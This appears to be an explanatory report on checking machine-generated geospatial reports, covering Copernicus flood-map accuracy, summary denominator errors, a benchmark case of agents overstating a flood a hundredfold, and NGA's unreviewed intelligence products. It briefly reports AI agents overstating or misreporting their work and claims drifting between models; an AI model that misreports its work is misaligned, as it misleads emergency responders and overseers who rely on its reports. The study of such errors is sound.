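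Checking a number's meaning may be easier for maps than for finance. Zhu and colleagues needed 216 rules to build their reference answers, and 194 were their own choices. A geospatial file often stores its coordinates, date and unit in a form a program can read. But unit errors are still possible. The financial forms switched from thousands of dollars to dollars in January 2023, and the scaled values in USGS's temperature files could cause similar errors.

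The 37% rate for software reports comes from agents that edit files, run tests and publish code. An agent that publishes flood maps to live systems has similar opportunities to overstate its work. A language model that only writes a paragraph at the end of a fixed pipeline takes few actions that it could misreport, though it can still exaggerate what the statistics mean.

Systems that pass findings from one model to another carry an extra risk, because the findings can change meaning along the way. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed unsupported statements through five steps, with a small model summarising the previous text at each step. When each step used a different model, only 31% of the statements kept their meaning to the end. When the same model handled all five steps, 63% did, rising to 97% when each statement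 came with a record of its source and level of support. Larger models would probably change the statements less, but a record like this would be easy to add to a geospatial system.

The biggest difference is that these audits treat the source as correct. A company's filing is the authority on what the company reported, and an experiment log shows what the experiment produced, but a number from a map is only an estimate. If a cloud shadow has inflated that number, as in the reservoir example, a report that copies it correctly would still pass every check on its value, meaning and arithmetic.

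## An automatic flood map compared with one made by analysts

A person who examined a map before its release might catch an error that checks on the report's text would miss. Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme, has a Global Flood Monitoring product (GFM), in which software maps floods in radar images without an analyst, and a Rapid Mapping service, in which analysts map particular disasters on request.

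### Three algorithms and a vote

GFM uses images from Sentinel-1, a group of European radar satellites that can see at night and through cloud. Calm water reflects the radar pulse away from the satellite like a mirror, so it looks dark in the image. Sand, tarmac and frozen fields can look dark too, as Wagner, Bauer-Marschallinger and colleagues (2026), in *The fully-automatic Sentinel-1 Global Flood Monitoring service*, explain. GFM therefore combines three algorithms from different institutes:

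- The German Aerospace Centre's algorithm looks for dark areas in a single image, using a threshold that it calculates from the image itself.
- The Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology's algorithm compares the image with the last one from the same orbit and looks for areas that have turned dark.
- The Vienna University of Technology's algorithm compares each pixel with the brightness that past images predict for that day of the year.

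GFM marks a 20-metre pixel as flooded if at least two of the three algorithms classify it as flooded. If one algorithm fails to run and the other two disagree, GFM uses the result with the higher likelihood, and marks the pixel as flooded if the likelihoods are equal. If only one algorithm runs, GFM uses its result. A pixel marked as flooded may therefore have been classified that way by all three algorithms or by only one.

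GFM then removes the water that is normally there, using a reference map for each month of the year. An error in a reference map causes an error in the flood map. For example, if the reference map leaves out a recently filled reservoir, GFM shows the reservoir as a flood. Wagner and colleagues also report that rice fields sometimes appear in the reference maps and sometimes in the flood maps.

### Likelihood, exclusion and advisory layers

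GFM publishes several other layers with each flood map, and three of them describe its uncertainty.

The likelihood layer gives the average of the algorithms' likelihoods for each pixel. If two algorithms each give a pixel a likelihood of 0.6 and vote for flood, while the third gives it 0.1, the map shows a flood but the likelihood layer shows only 0.43. *Estimating ensemble likelihoods for the Sentinel-1 based Global Flood Monitoring product* (2023) uses a flood in Myanmar to show how users can see such disagreements in this layer.

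Users can also make their own flood map by choosing a likelihood threshold. Misra and colleagues used 0.3 in the test that Wagner and colleagues cite. An agent that chose 0.5 would map a smaller flooded area from the same data, so its report should state the threshold.

The exclusion mask marks places where the radar can't map floods reliably. It covers 69.9% of the world's land outside Antarctica. Much of this is high ground that rarely floods, because GFM excludes everything more than 15 metres above the nearest stream or river. That rule and other terrain effects account for 54.2% of the land. Dense forests and cities account for 32.0%, and surfaces that always look dark to radar, mostly in deserts, for 11.8%. These areas overlap. The published mask combines all the reasons into a single yes-or-no layer, so a user who has only the mask can't tell an excluded hillside from an excluded town.

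Two advisory flags cover temporary problems. One marks regions where frost, snow or dry soil may have darkened the image, and the other marks areas where wind may have roughened the water and hidden a flood. Flagged pixels stay on the flood map, so an agent that adds up the flooded pixels will include them.

### Fast maps, but only when a satellite passes

On a normal day, GFM delivers a map less than five hours after the satellite takes the image. Most of that time passes before GFM receives the data, and its own processing and delivery take less than two hours.

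The wait for the satellite can be much longer. With two satellites working, Sentinel-1 passes over most of Europe every one to three days, but over much of the rest of the world only every six to twelve, so a short flood can begin and end between passes.

Wagner and colleagues checked GFM against 104 floods from 2022 to 2024, when only one of the satellites was working:

| Continent | Floods | Detected | Missed | No image | Land under the exclusion mask |
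|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 70.3% |
| Asia | 20 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 71.1% |
| South America | 20 | 14 | 4 | 2 | 81.7% |
| Africa | 20 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 71.6% |
| North America | 15 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 66.0% |
| Oceania | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 58.8% |
| Total | 104 | 73 | 21 | 10 | 69.9% |

All 31 floods that GFM missed or had no image of were small or medium-sized. The 70% detection rate is generous because the researchers searched whole river catchments for any sign of the flood. A map that showed only the last puddles a week after the peak could count as a detection. Coverage has improved since then because a second satellite returned to service during 2025.

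### How accurate is GFM?

The evaluators compare GFM's flood maps with maps that trained people make from the same radar images. The main score, the critical success index (CSI), is the area flooded on both maps divided by the area flooded on at least one. DisasterAgent uses the same measure to match regions.

The European Commission's target is 70%, which allows large errors in the total area. If GFM shows 50 square kilometres of flood and scores 70%, the flooded area on the analysts' map could be anywhere from 35 square kilometres, if all of GFM's errors were false floods, to 71, if they were all missed floods.

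Wagner and colleagues report two tests of an early version. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which is responsible for the service, published a third in July 2026:

| Test | GFM version | CSI for floods | Floods that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 floods from 2017 to 2023 | 2.1 | 11.0% to 81.1% | 7 of 12 |
| Random points worldwide | 2.1 | 43.7% ± 0.8 | Not applicable |
| 12 floods, ten of them from 2025 | 3.2 and 4 | 63.4% to 89.1% | 10 of 12 |

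The newer versions are probably better. The Joint Research Centre ran versions 3.2 and 4 on the same three floods, and the scores improved significantly for two and stayed the same for the third. But the first and last rows cover different floods, so not all of the gain between them may come from the software.

GFM performed worst in the worldwide test, which used about 55,000 points across all the map's classes. The other two tests used floods that the evaluators had selected, so they can't measure how often GFM reports a flood where there is none. Wagner and colleagues argue that validation should also cover images without floods, which make up most of what GFM processes.

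Overall accuracy would hide most of these problems, as it did for the forest-loss map. Overall accuracy was above 95% for every flood in the first test, including the one with a CSI of 11.0%.

The worldwide results also varied by climate, from a CSI of 74.2% in extremely hot and moist regions to 36.2% in hot and arid ones. Deserts are difficult to map because dry sand can look like water. The regional scores probably cover normal water as well as floods, since 11 of the 14 are higher than the worldwide score for floods alone.

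*Evaluating Copernicus Global Flood Monitoring (GFM) Service trade-offs* (Garg, He and colleagues, 2026) compared GFM with same-day high-resolution maps of 20 floods. GFM did well on large floods and worse on small, local ones. Many errors came from the reference maps of normal water rather than from water detection. Consistent with this, the Joint Research Centre's scores for the reference water mask were only 31.3% in northern Togo, 38.9% in northern Thailand and 53.1% in eastern India.

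Land cover also affects how well other systems map floods. Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits of satellite-based flood mapping*, tested Prithvi-EO-2.0, a model from NASA and IBM, on 19 floods. The overlap with reference maps was 52% on cropland but only 4% among trees and in built-up areas. GFM excludes most such places from its maps.

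### Maps made on request

Rapid Mapping starts with a request from an authorised user. Each participating country has one, usually its civil protection authority, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Manual for CEMS-Rapid Mapping Products* (2020). Analysts work around the clock with optical and radar images, whose pixels are typically smaller than 10 metres.

| | GFM | Rapid Mapping |
|---|---|---|
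| What starts a map | Each new Sentinel-1 radar image of ice-free land | A request through an authorised user |
| Typical pixel size | 20 metres | Under 10 metres |
| Time allowed or taken | Usually under 5 hours after the satellite takes the image | Up to 7 hours for flood extent after analysts receive the image |
| Built-up areas | Excluded | Analysts can map them and grade the damage |
| Does a person work on the map before release? | No | Yes |

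The time limit for Rapid Mapping doesn't include the time needed to make the request and obtain an image. During wildfires in Spain in August 2025, the first maps arrived nine hours after the request, according to Consorseguros Digital, a Spanish insurance magazine. Still, Rapid Mapping can sometimes produce a map sooner after a disaster starts than the automatic system can, because it can use many satellites. If a river floods on Tuesday and Sentinel-1 doesn't pass until Friday, an analyst with an image from another satellite could finish a map on Wednesday.

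GFM monitors a far larger area than the on-demand service. It processes hundreds of radar acquisitions a day, while European users activated the on-demand service for 12 floods between 1 September and 8 October 2024, according to *Copernicus in Emergencies*, a page from Belgium's science policy office (BELSPO). No team of analysts could check every Sentinel-1 image for floods.

GFM's automatic maps exclude urban areas by design, so they could not have shown which streets were under water when floods ran through densely populated towns around Valencia in October 2024. Telespazio (2025), a company that works on Rapid Mapping, lists 224 deaths and describes a request for maps of the flood's extent, its development and the damage.

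### How much do the analysts add?

None of these studies compares a GFM map with a Rapid Mapping map of the same flood. Such a comparison would not isolate the value of human review, because the analysts also have sharper images, can choose among satellites and know from the request where to look. A GFM algorithm might also do much better with those images.

The accuracy tests come closer to comparing the software with analysts, because both interpret the same radar images. But the tests treat the human version as correct. Wagner and colleagues accept that the interpreters probably made errors, and that the evaluations of individual floods did not measure how much interpreters disagreed. A low CSI could therefore be partly due to interpreters' errors, and the tests can't show how often analysts map a flood incorrectly.

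GFM's known errors give a better idea of what a reviewer could catch. In January 2024, flooded fields in the Netherlands began to freeze. Frost darkens a radar image as water does, and Wagner and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell from the images which parts of that flood map are right. An analyst could not have solved this by looking at the radar image again, but might have by checking an optical image or calling a local official. In Iran, where moving sand probably caused a false flood detection, a weather report alone might have raised doubts.

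So reviewers would add most when they have information that the software lacks, as with the verifier that sees evidence from inside a tool.

The Austrian company EODC leads the consortium that runs GFM, and its *GFM quality assessment* describes how evaluators check the service against set targets every quarter. These checks have led to improvements. For example, filters that removed noise from the maps had also removed small floods, and a 2025 update partly fixed this. But the checks are validation rather than human review, because the evaluators assess only about a dozen floods a year, usually long after emergency teams have used the maps.

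A service could have people review only the most doubtful maps. Kolluru and colleagues suggest identifying these by fragmentation, the number of separate flood patches per square kilometre of flood. For Prithvi, maps with fewer than five patches per square kilometre consistently scored well, and those with more than 15 consistently scored badly. This rule comes from only 19 floods and a different system, so it would need to be tested on GFM. GFM's advisory flags and likelihoods could also help select maps for review.

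To measure how much human review improves accuracy, a service could have analysts correct a random half of its automatic maps, then compare both halves with ground surveys. It should also record how long the corrections delay each map, because even a better map is of little use for an evacuation if it arrives afterward.

### "5% of the district flooded"

A language model that summarises a flood map can discard its uncertainty in a single sentence. Suppose GFM shows 50 square kilometres of flood in a district of 1,000 square kilometres, and the exclusion mask covers 300 of them. (All the figures in this example are invented.) An agent that divides the flood by the district writes:

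> 5% of the district flooded.

This sentence treats the 300 excluded square kilometres as dry, but GFM did not find them dry. It could not assess them. The right denominator is the area it could assess:

50 / (1,000 − 300) = 7.1%

The map therefore supports this sentence:

> Floodwater covered 7.1% of the observable area, and 30% of the district was unobserved.

It would also be wrong to apply the 7.1% to the whole district, which would give 71 square kilometres of flood. Unlike the rest, the excluded land is mainly hills, forests and towns. If the map is accurate for the land it covers, the flooded share of the district is between 5% (if all the excluded land stayed dry) and 35% (if all of it flooded).

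Other data could narrow this range. If an elevation map shows that 200 of the excluded square kilometres are well above any river, they probably stayed dry. The upper limit then drops to 15%, because only the remaining 100, perhaps a town and a forest on the valley floor, are still counted as possibly flooded. An agent could easily do this calculation if the pipeline gave it the exclusion mask and the elevation map.

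The wrong denominator can also change which district gets help first. Suppose a second district of the same size has 60 square kilometres of mapped flood and no excluded land. As a share of total area, the flood covers 5% of the first district and 6% of the second, so the second looks worse. If only observable land is counted, the figures are 7.1% and 6%, and the first looks worse. The map therefore can't show which district has more flooding.

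GFM's estimate of the affected population has the same gap. The software overlays the flood map on a grid of where people live, so it counts nobody in an excluded town. If the district's main town, with 40,000 residents, is excluded and the software counts 3,000 affected people elsewhere, a reported total of 3,000 could be far too low.

A summary can lose other information in similar ways:

| What the agent ignores | What it might write | Why the map doesn't support it |
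|---|---|---|
| Advisory flag | "Twelve square kilometres of farmland flooded overnight." | Frost may have darkened the fields |
| Normal water | "Water covers 50 square kilometres of the district." | The flood layer leaves out rivers and lakes at their usual size |
| Time of the image | "The flood peaked at 50 square kilometres." | The satellite passed once, perhaps before or after the peak |

The mistake in the second row is easy to make because flood products differ in which water they map. GFM's main layer shows only temporary floodwater, while OPERA DSWx, another satellite product, shows all surface water. When Kolluru and colleagues compared Prithvi's maps with both, the model appeared to map too much water in all 19 comparisons with GFM and too little in 9 of the 12 with DSWx.

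A careful report on the district could read:

When the satellite passed on the evening of 3 June, the automatic map showed about 50 square kilometres of floodwater, or 7.1% of the area it could assess. It could not assess 30% of the district, including the main town, which may also have flooded.

The figure of 50 square kilometres still has no margin of error. As with forest loss, that would take a reference sample.

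### Language models that write flood reports

No published system appears to use a language model to write reports from GFM's layers. Building one would not be hard, since GFM's data are free and programs can download them. Two systems from 2026 do something similar with Sentinel-1 images.

*Beyond detection* (2026) describes a team of agents for responding to disasters from aboard a satellite. Its flood agent runs specialised tools on the radar image, and a language model turns their outputs into a short structured report with a verdict of flood or no flood and an explanation. Because the verdict has only these two options, any note that the radar could not assess the area would have to go in the explanation.

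*GeoDisaster* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents that analyse disasters, includes an example of a faulty report. The agents had to map a flood in a radar image and separate known water from water outside its usual limits. The tool returned a "flood percentage" of 0.536728 and a flooded area of 137,447 square metres. The final answer gave the percentage as 53.67%.

The tool's number was already a percentage, so the flood covered about 0.54% of the image, and the agents overstated its share a hundredfold. The flooded area could have exposed the mistake, because if it were 53.67% of the image, the whole image would cover only about 0.26 square kilometres, a square roughly 500 metres on each side, rather than about 25.6 square kilometres. A program that divided the flooded area by the image area would have caught this before release.

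The answer also did not separate known water from floodwater, so even with the decimal point in the right place, a reader could not have told how much of the 0.54% was floodwater.

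## Intelligence reports labelled as untouched by human hands

The agents in GeoDisaster overstated a flood a hundredfold, but only in a test. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces intelligence from satellite and aerial images, already circulates machine-made products at the highest levels of government without human review. It labels them "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence).

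The label makes clear that nobody checked the product. It does little to help readers decide whether to believe the product, because NGA does not appear to have published an error rate for products of this kind.

### From drone footage to finished products

The US military turned to image-recognition software because it was filming more than its people could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes a case in which five people stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, whose software picks out objects in such footage. NGA took over the geospatial part of the project in January 2023, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

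Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told an industry audience that the agency's models were producing millions of detections a day by May 2025 (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). A detection is one object that a model has marked in an image, such as a truck. Whitworth described using AI to sift through these detections.

On 3 June 2025, Whitworth announced that NGA was sending out finished products that no person had worked on. Each one has a standard frame labelling it as a product that "has not been touched by human hands", he said, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. He suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 US intelligence agencies to use such a warning routinely.

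Whitworth also said that in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, a model may need to be "humble enough" to accept that a human has to double-check it. These exceptions seem to cover most of what NGA does, because he had summed up its whole mission in almost the same words, "targeting, warning, safety", in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, recorded in its *Transforming Terrain*. In the reported remarks, he doesn't explain which products can go out unchecked. Routine counts of ships in a quiet port are a plausible guess.

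### What the label shows

The frame includes a matrix that distinguishes between images where software did the "exploitation" (analysis) and those where it did only the dissemination (formatting and sending). An NGA spokesperson told Breaking Defense that software also generates the label's text, using information included in the product. The spokesperson could not release the text or a picture of the template.

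The two kinds of automation can fail differently. Suppose a report states that 12 bombers are standing at an airfield:

| Who analysed the image | Who sent the report | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Software | The analyst counted 12, but the software attached the count to an older image |
| Software | A person | The model counted two decoys, and the sender never looked at the image |
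| Software | Software | Either of these, with nobody in a position to notice |

NGA has a system that fits the top row. Analysts write a report once, and software fills in every other format and channel. Gina Hurtado, an NGA programme manager, explained this at a July 2026 event described in *Mission Focus*, from USGIF, an American association for the geospatial intelligence field. Faults in that kind of software are easier to find. A speaker in USGIF's *GEOINTeraction Tuesday* prefers plain automation to AI for dissemination because it is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output.

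Whitworth's phrase "100 percent machine-generated" accurately describes only products in the bottom row of the matrix. It is unclear whether products in the other two rows also carry that phrase, which would leave the matrix as the only sign that a person took part.

Software writes the label from information in the product, so the label can't reflect a problem that the pipeline failed to record. If the model misclassified the decoys as bombers, the count would still be 12 and the image would still be correctly labelled as analysed by a machine.

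### Changes since June 2025

Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp took over from Whitworth in November 2025. In May 2026 she promised a "blueprint for becoming an AI first organization" and said that humans would "remain in the loop on decisions that matter the most", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). A month later, Dille reported for the technology news site MeriTalk that the blueprint was still forthcoming.

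A decision can have a human in the loop even if no human has reviewed the report behind it. A commander who reads a report and decides what to do is in the loop, whether or not anyone has compared the report with the image.

Neither Bredenkamp's testimony to Congress in April 2026 nor the press accounts of the blueprint mention the label, so it is unclear whether NGA still uses it in the same form, or on how many products.

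In April 2026 the CIA revealed its first intelligence report written without human involvement. *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (Semafor, 2026) reports that it may be the first of its kind. Ten months earlier, however, NGA had described its own products as untouched by people. The CIA may have meant a written analysis and NGA an annotated image.

In October 2024, the Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) prohibited reports based solely on AI output unless they gave readers sufficient warning of this. It also presumed that using AI as the only means of producing finished intelligence analysis was "high impact". Agencies had 180 days to start following extra safeguards for such uses, such as testing the system in realistic conditions and assessing how they would measure and limit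 its errors. That deadline passed six weeks before Whitworth's announcement. The timing suggests a connection, but he did not mention the framework in the remarks that Breaking Defense reported.

The framework has probably lost its force. In June 2026, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the Biden-era memorandum that the framework accompanied, together with its "associated guidance". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticises the new memorandum for giving agencies little information on how to protect rights in practice. NSPM-11 called for a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, by early September. It does not require that policy to keep the warning to readers, though NGA could keep its label voluntarily.

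### How often are the products wrong?

Whitworth described warning and the identification of targets as a "no-fail mission" in an interview with The Cipher Brief. He said the best way to judge the year was "how quickly you're running inference", which means applying a trained model to new images. He reported that the delay in running the models had fallen by 80% in a year, but a model can run faster without making fewer mistakes.

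NGA assesses some models through an accreditation pilot, launched in September 2024, that examines how developers built and tested them (NGA, 2024). Whitworth wanted common standards for accuracy, precision and errors in location, according to GovCIO's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*. By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models. Like the quarterly checks on the automatic flood maps, accreditation is validation rather than human review.

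The missing rates matter a great deal to a reader. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 10% chance that a missile launcher is hidden at some site, and then a machine-generated report places one there. The model detects 90% of real launchers. If it also reports a launcher at a share f of empty sites, the chance that this one is real is

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × f)

The answer is 91% if false reports occur at 1% of empty sites and 33% if they occur at 20%, but the label would look the same in both cases.

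A single published rate would not be enough, because the rate could change with the place and the season. Manson recounts that in early 2022 the models had not been adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, and that American teams had the algorithms retrained overnight. A reader in Kyiv would have learned very little from a rate measured in another country, and a rate from before the retraining would have applied to a model no longer in use. A useful label would therefore also identify the model version and the test conditions.

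### What human analysts have to disclose

US intelligence agencies already have rules on how a report should express doubt. Congress demanded better standards in 2004, after the 9/11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The current rules are directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies.

ODNI's *ICD 203* calls for analysts to express the uncertainty in their major judgments, explain its basis, and describe what affects the quality of their sources, such as age, gaps or possible deception. ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires sourcing information in every released version of a covered product, with some exceptions. The kinds of sourcing information it lists are citations in the text, citations in an appendix, descriptions of single sources,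 and a summary of the whole source base.

Applied to the invented airfield, the directives would lead to something like this:

> Twelve probable bombers were at the airfield at 09:40 on 3 June. The count comes from one satellite image. Our confidence is moderate because thin cloud covered part of the northern apron and decoys have appeared at the site before.

A reader of this paragraph knows what might be wrong with it and what to request next, such as a radar image of the northern apron. The label "machine-generated GEOINT" doesn't provide this information because it describes only how the product was made. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026) treats that as a separate matter from the accuracy and reliability of the information.

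The rest of the NGA product may contain the time, the source and a confidence score, though no complete example is public. The label only has to cover what readers can't find elsewhere in the product. It is also unclear whether a machine-generated product counts as "covered" under Directive 206. If software only lists the ships in a port, NGA could argue that the list is data rather than analysis.

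Panellists at USGIF's July event said that AI tools, unlike traditional products, generally don't communicate confidence, source reliability or uncertainty. They suggested a standard for AI output that would cover all three, plus the tool's validation history. ODNI has had a narrower standard since December 2024, for citing open-source and commercial data, including AI-powered services, according to Federal News Network. That could affect NGA, which buys analysis from companies, but a citation to a company's detection service would still not show readers how often the service is wrong. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* makes the organisation that produces an assessment responsible for evaluating error rates, which seems right, since only the producer has the test data.

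Whitworth wanted the label to let readers "assess and possibly ask additional questions". Readers can ask an analyst to look at the image, wait for another satellite, or set the report aside, but they can't tell from the label how much to discount the number 12. A provenance record would let readers with the clearance and the time trace that number back to the image and the model.

### The European rule on AI-written text

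Under Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, human review can replace the label. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Disclosure is also not required where the law authorises the use of AI to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime.

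The Act as adopted in 2024 applies this duty from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act. The proposal included extra time for some companies to add machine-readable marks to AI output, but no delay to Article 50(4).

The rule would not cover NGA's products, because they go to officials rather than the public and because the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The rule could cover a company in Europe that posts AI-written flood bulletins on its website. The duty concerns text, so a flood map without text would probably not fall under this part of the article, even if an algorithm generated the whole map.

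The company can qualify for the exemption without showing that its review catches errors. An editor might read a bulletin for style and approve "5% of the district flooded" without opening the exclusion mask. The bulletin could then appear without a label, and its readers would know less about its origin than readers of an NGA product do. An organisation would be responsible for the mistake, though, and a publisher that expects complaints has a reason to check more carefully. NGA's readers also know which agency to blame, but the White House memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use of AI, not specifically for the accuracy of each report.

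### The argument for release without review

NGA's officials have not set out a formal argument for releasing products unchecked. Pieced together from what they have said, it might run like this:

1. Satellites collect more images than analysts can examine.
2. A report that waits for an analyst can arrive too late to be useful.
3. Analysts are scarce, and their time is better spent on harder questions.
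4. For some products, the real choice is therefore between an unchecked report and no report.
5. An unchecked report with a warning is better than no report.

Bredenkamp (2026) told Congress that NGA will take in more than three times as much data by fiscal year 2032, and Hurtado said that its models already make far more detections than analysts can validate. If there were a million detections a day and each took 30 seconds to check, checking them all would take about 1,040 people working eight-hour days. NGA employs roughly 16,000 people, most of whom have other work.

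But reviewers would have to check only the products that NGA releases, not every detection, and one product may summarise thousands of detections. NGA has not published the number of labelled products, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewing them all is feasible.

Even if there are too many products to review them all, analysts can still measure the error rate by checking a random sample. The sample size needed for a given margin of error barely depends on the total number of products. If analysts checked 400 randomly chosen products and found 5% of them wrong, the margin of error would be about 2.1 percentage points, whether NGA had released 10,000 products or 10 million. At half an hour per product, the check would take 200 hours. I think any agency that can't review everything can at least check a sample.

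Speed is a stronger reason to skip human review for some products than for others. NGA's automated tools can make a map in 20 minutes instead of about two months, according to Whitworth, and the agency used them to produce 7,500 maps of Latin America in about eight weeks. If checking a map took an hour, 24 people working 40 hours a week could have checked all of them in those eight weeks, delaying each map by hours.

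During one targeting exercise, a unit using Maven cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes, so even a ten-minute check could have been a large share of the total. But a false report used in targeting can kill civilians, and Whitworth listed targeting among the work that may need a human check. NGA could sometimes avoid choosing between speed and review by releasing a product at once, having an analyst check it afterwards and sending a correction if necessary. That would work for a ship count, but a correction would come too late if a strike had already happened.

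The shortage of analysts isn't clearly a reason to drop review either. Chris Parrett, who directs NGA's Rapid Capabilities Office, said at the USGIF event that imagery analysts spend much of their time building slides. That is a good reason to automate the slides, and analysts could use the hours saved to check reports.

Panellists had a more ambitious plan, in which one analyst would responsibly oversee perhaps a thousand or more processes at once. With a thousand processes, an eight-hour day leaves 29 seconds for each. Hurtado proposed having one model detect objects and another validate them, with analysts reviewing only the higher-confidence results. This would save a lot of work, but a launcher detected with low confidence would never reach an analyst. Two similar models might also make the same mistake, as RSure-Agent and its verifier might.

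Whether an unchecked report is better than no report depends on what the reader would do with each. A false report that only leads an analyst to open an image wastes a few minutes, but a commander who stops watching a site because of a false "no activity" report would have been better off with no report. Without error rates, neither NGA's critics nor its readers can settle the question.

### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

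Review is useful only if reviewers notice mistakes, and experiments give reason to doubt that they do. People tend to accept a machine's answer even when they are able to see that it is wrong, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The 2024 framework directed agencies to train staff to guard against it.

The closest experiment to imagery analysis comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong. The radiologists' accuracy fell sharply on those images:

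| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the veterans gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flying task, with or without a computer that flagged problems. When the computer failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for those without it. When it gave wrong advice, students followed it 65% of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. A reviewer of a machine-generated report could make either mistake, by missing a launcher that the model missed or by approving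 a decoy that it marked as a launcher.

Rare errors are even harder to spot. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find targets in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If a better model makes fewer mistakes, reviewers could therefore miss a larger share of them.

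Suppose that 50 of 1,000 NGA products are wrong and that reviewers perform like the very experienced radiologists. They would correct about 23 of the 50. But those radiologists gave a wrong grade about 18% of the time when the suggestion was right. At that rate, reviewers would introduce errors into about 168 of the 950 correct products, so review would add more errors than it removed.

Imagery analysts would probably introduce errors into far fewer correct products, because grading a mammogram involves more judgment than counting aircraft. Both rates also come from a test in which 30% of the suggestions were wrong, compared with 5% of the products in this example, so they may not apply here. Still, an agency that wants to know whether review helps has to measure how many errors reviewers fix and how many they introduce.

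These results weaken the case for a quick human check, but they don't necessarily support releasing products without one. The reader of an unreviewed product is also looking at a machine's answer, usually with less time than a reviewer and without the original image. If trained specialists defer to a wrong suggestion while looking at the X-ray, a warning label may not do much to protect a general who sees only the number 12.

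Better review would reduce the temptation to defer to the machine. An analyst could count the aircraft before seeing the machine's count, and look again only if the two differ. Supervisors could also slip products with known errors into the queue, as airport security does with fake weapons in X-ray images of bags. If reviewers caught 30 of 100 planted errors, NGA would know its review was weak and could say so on the label.
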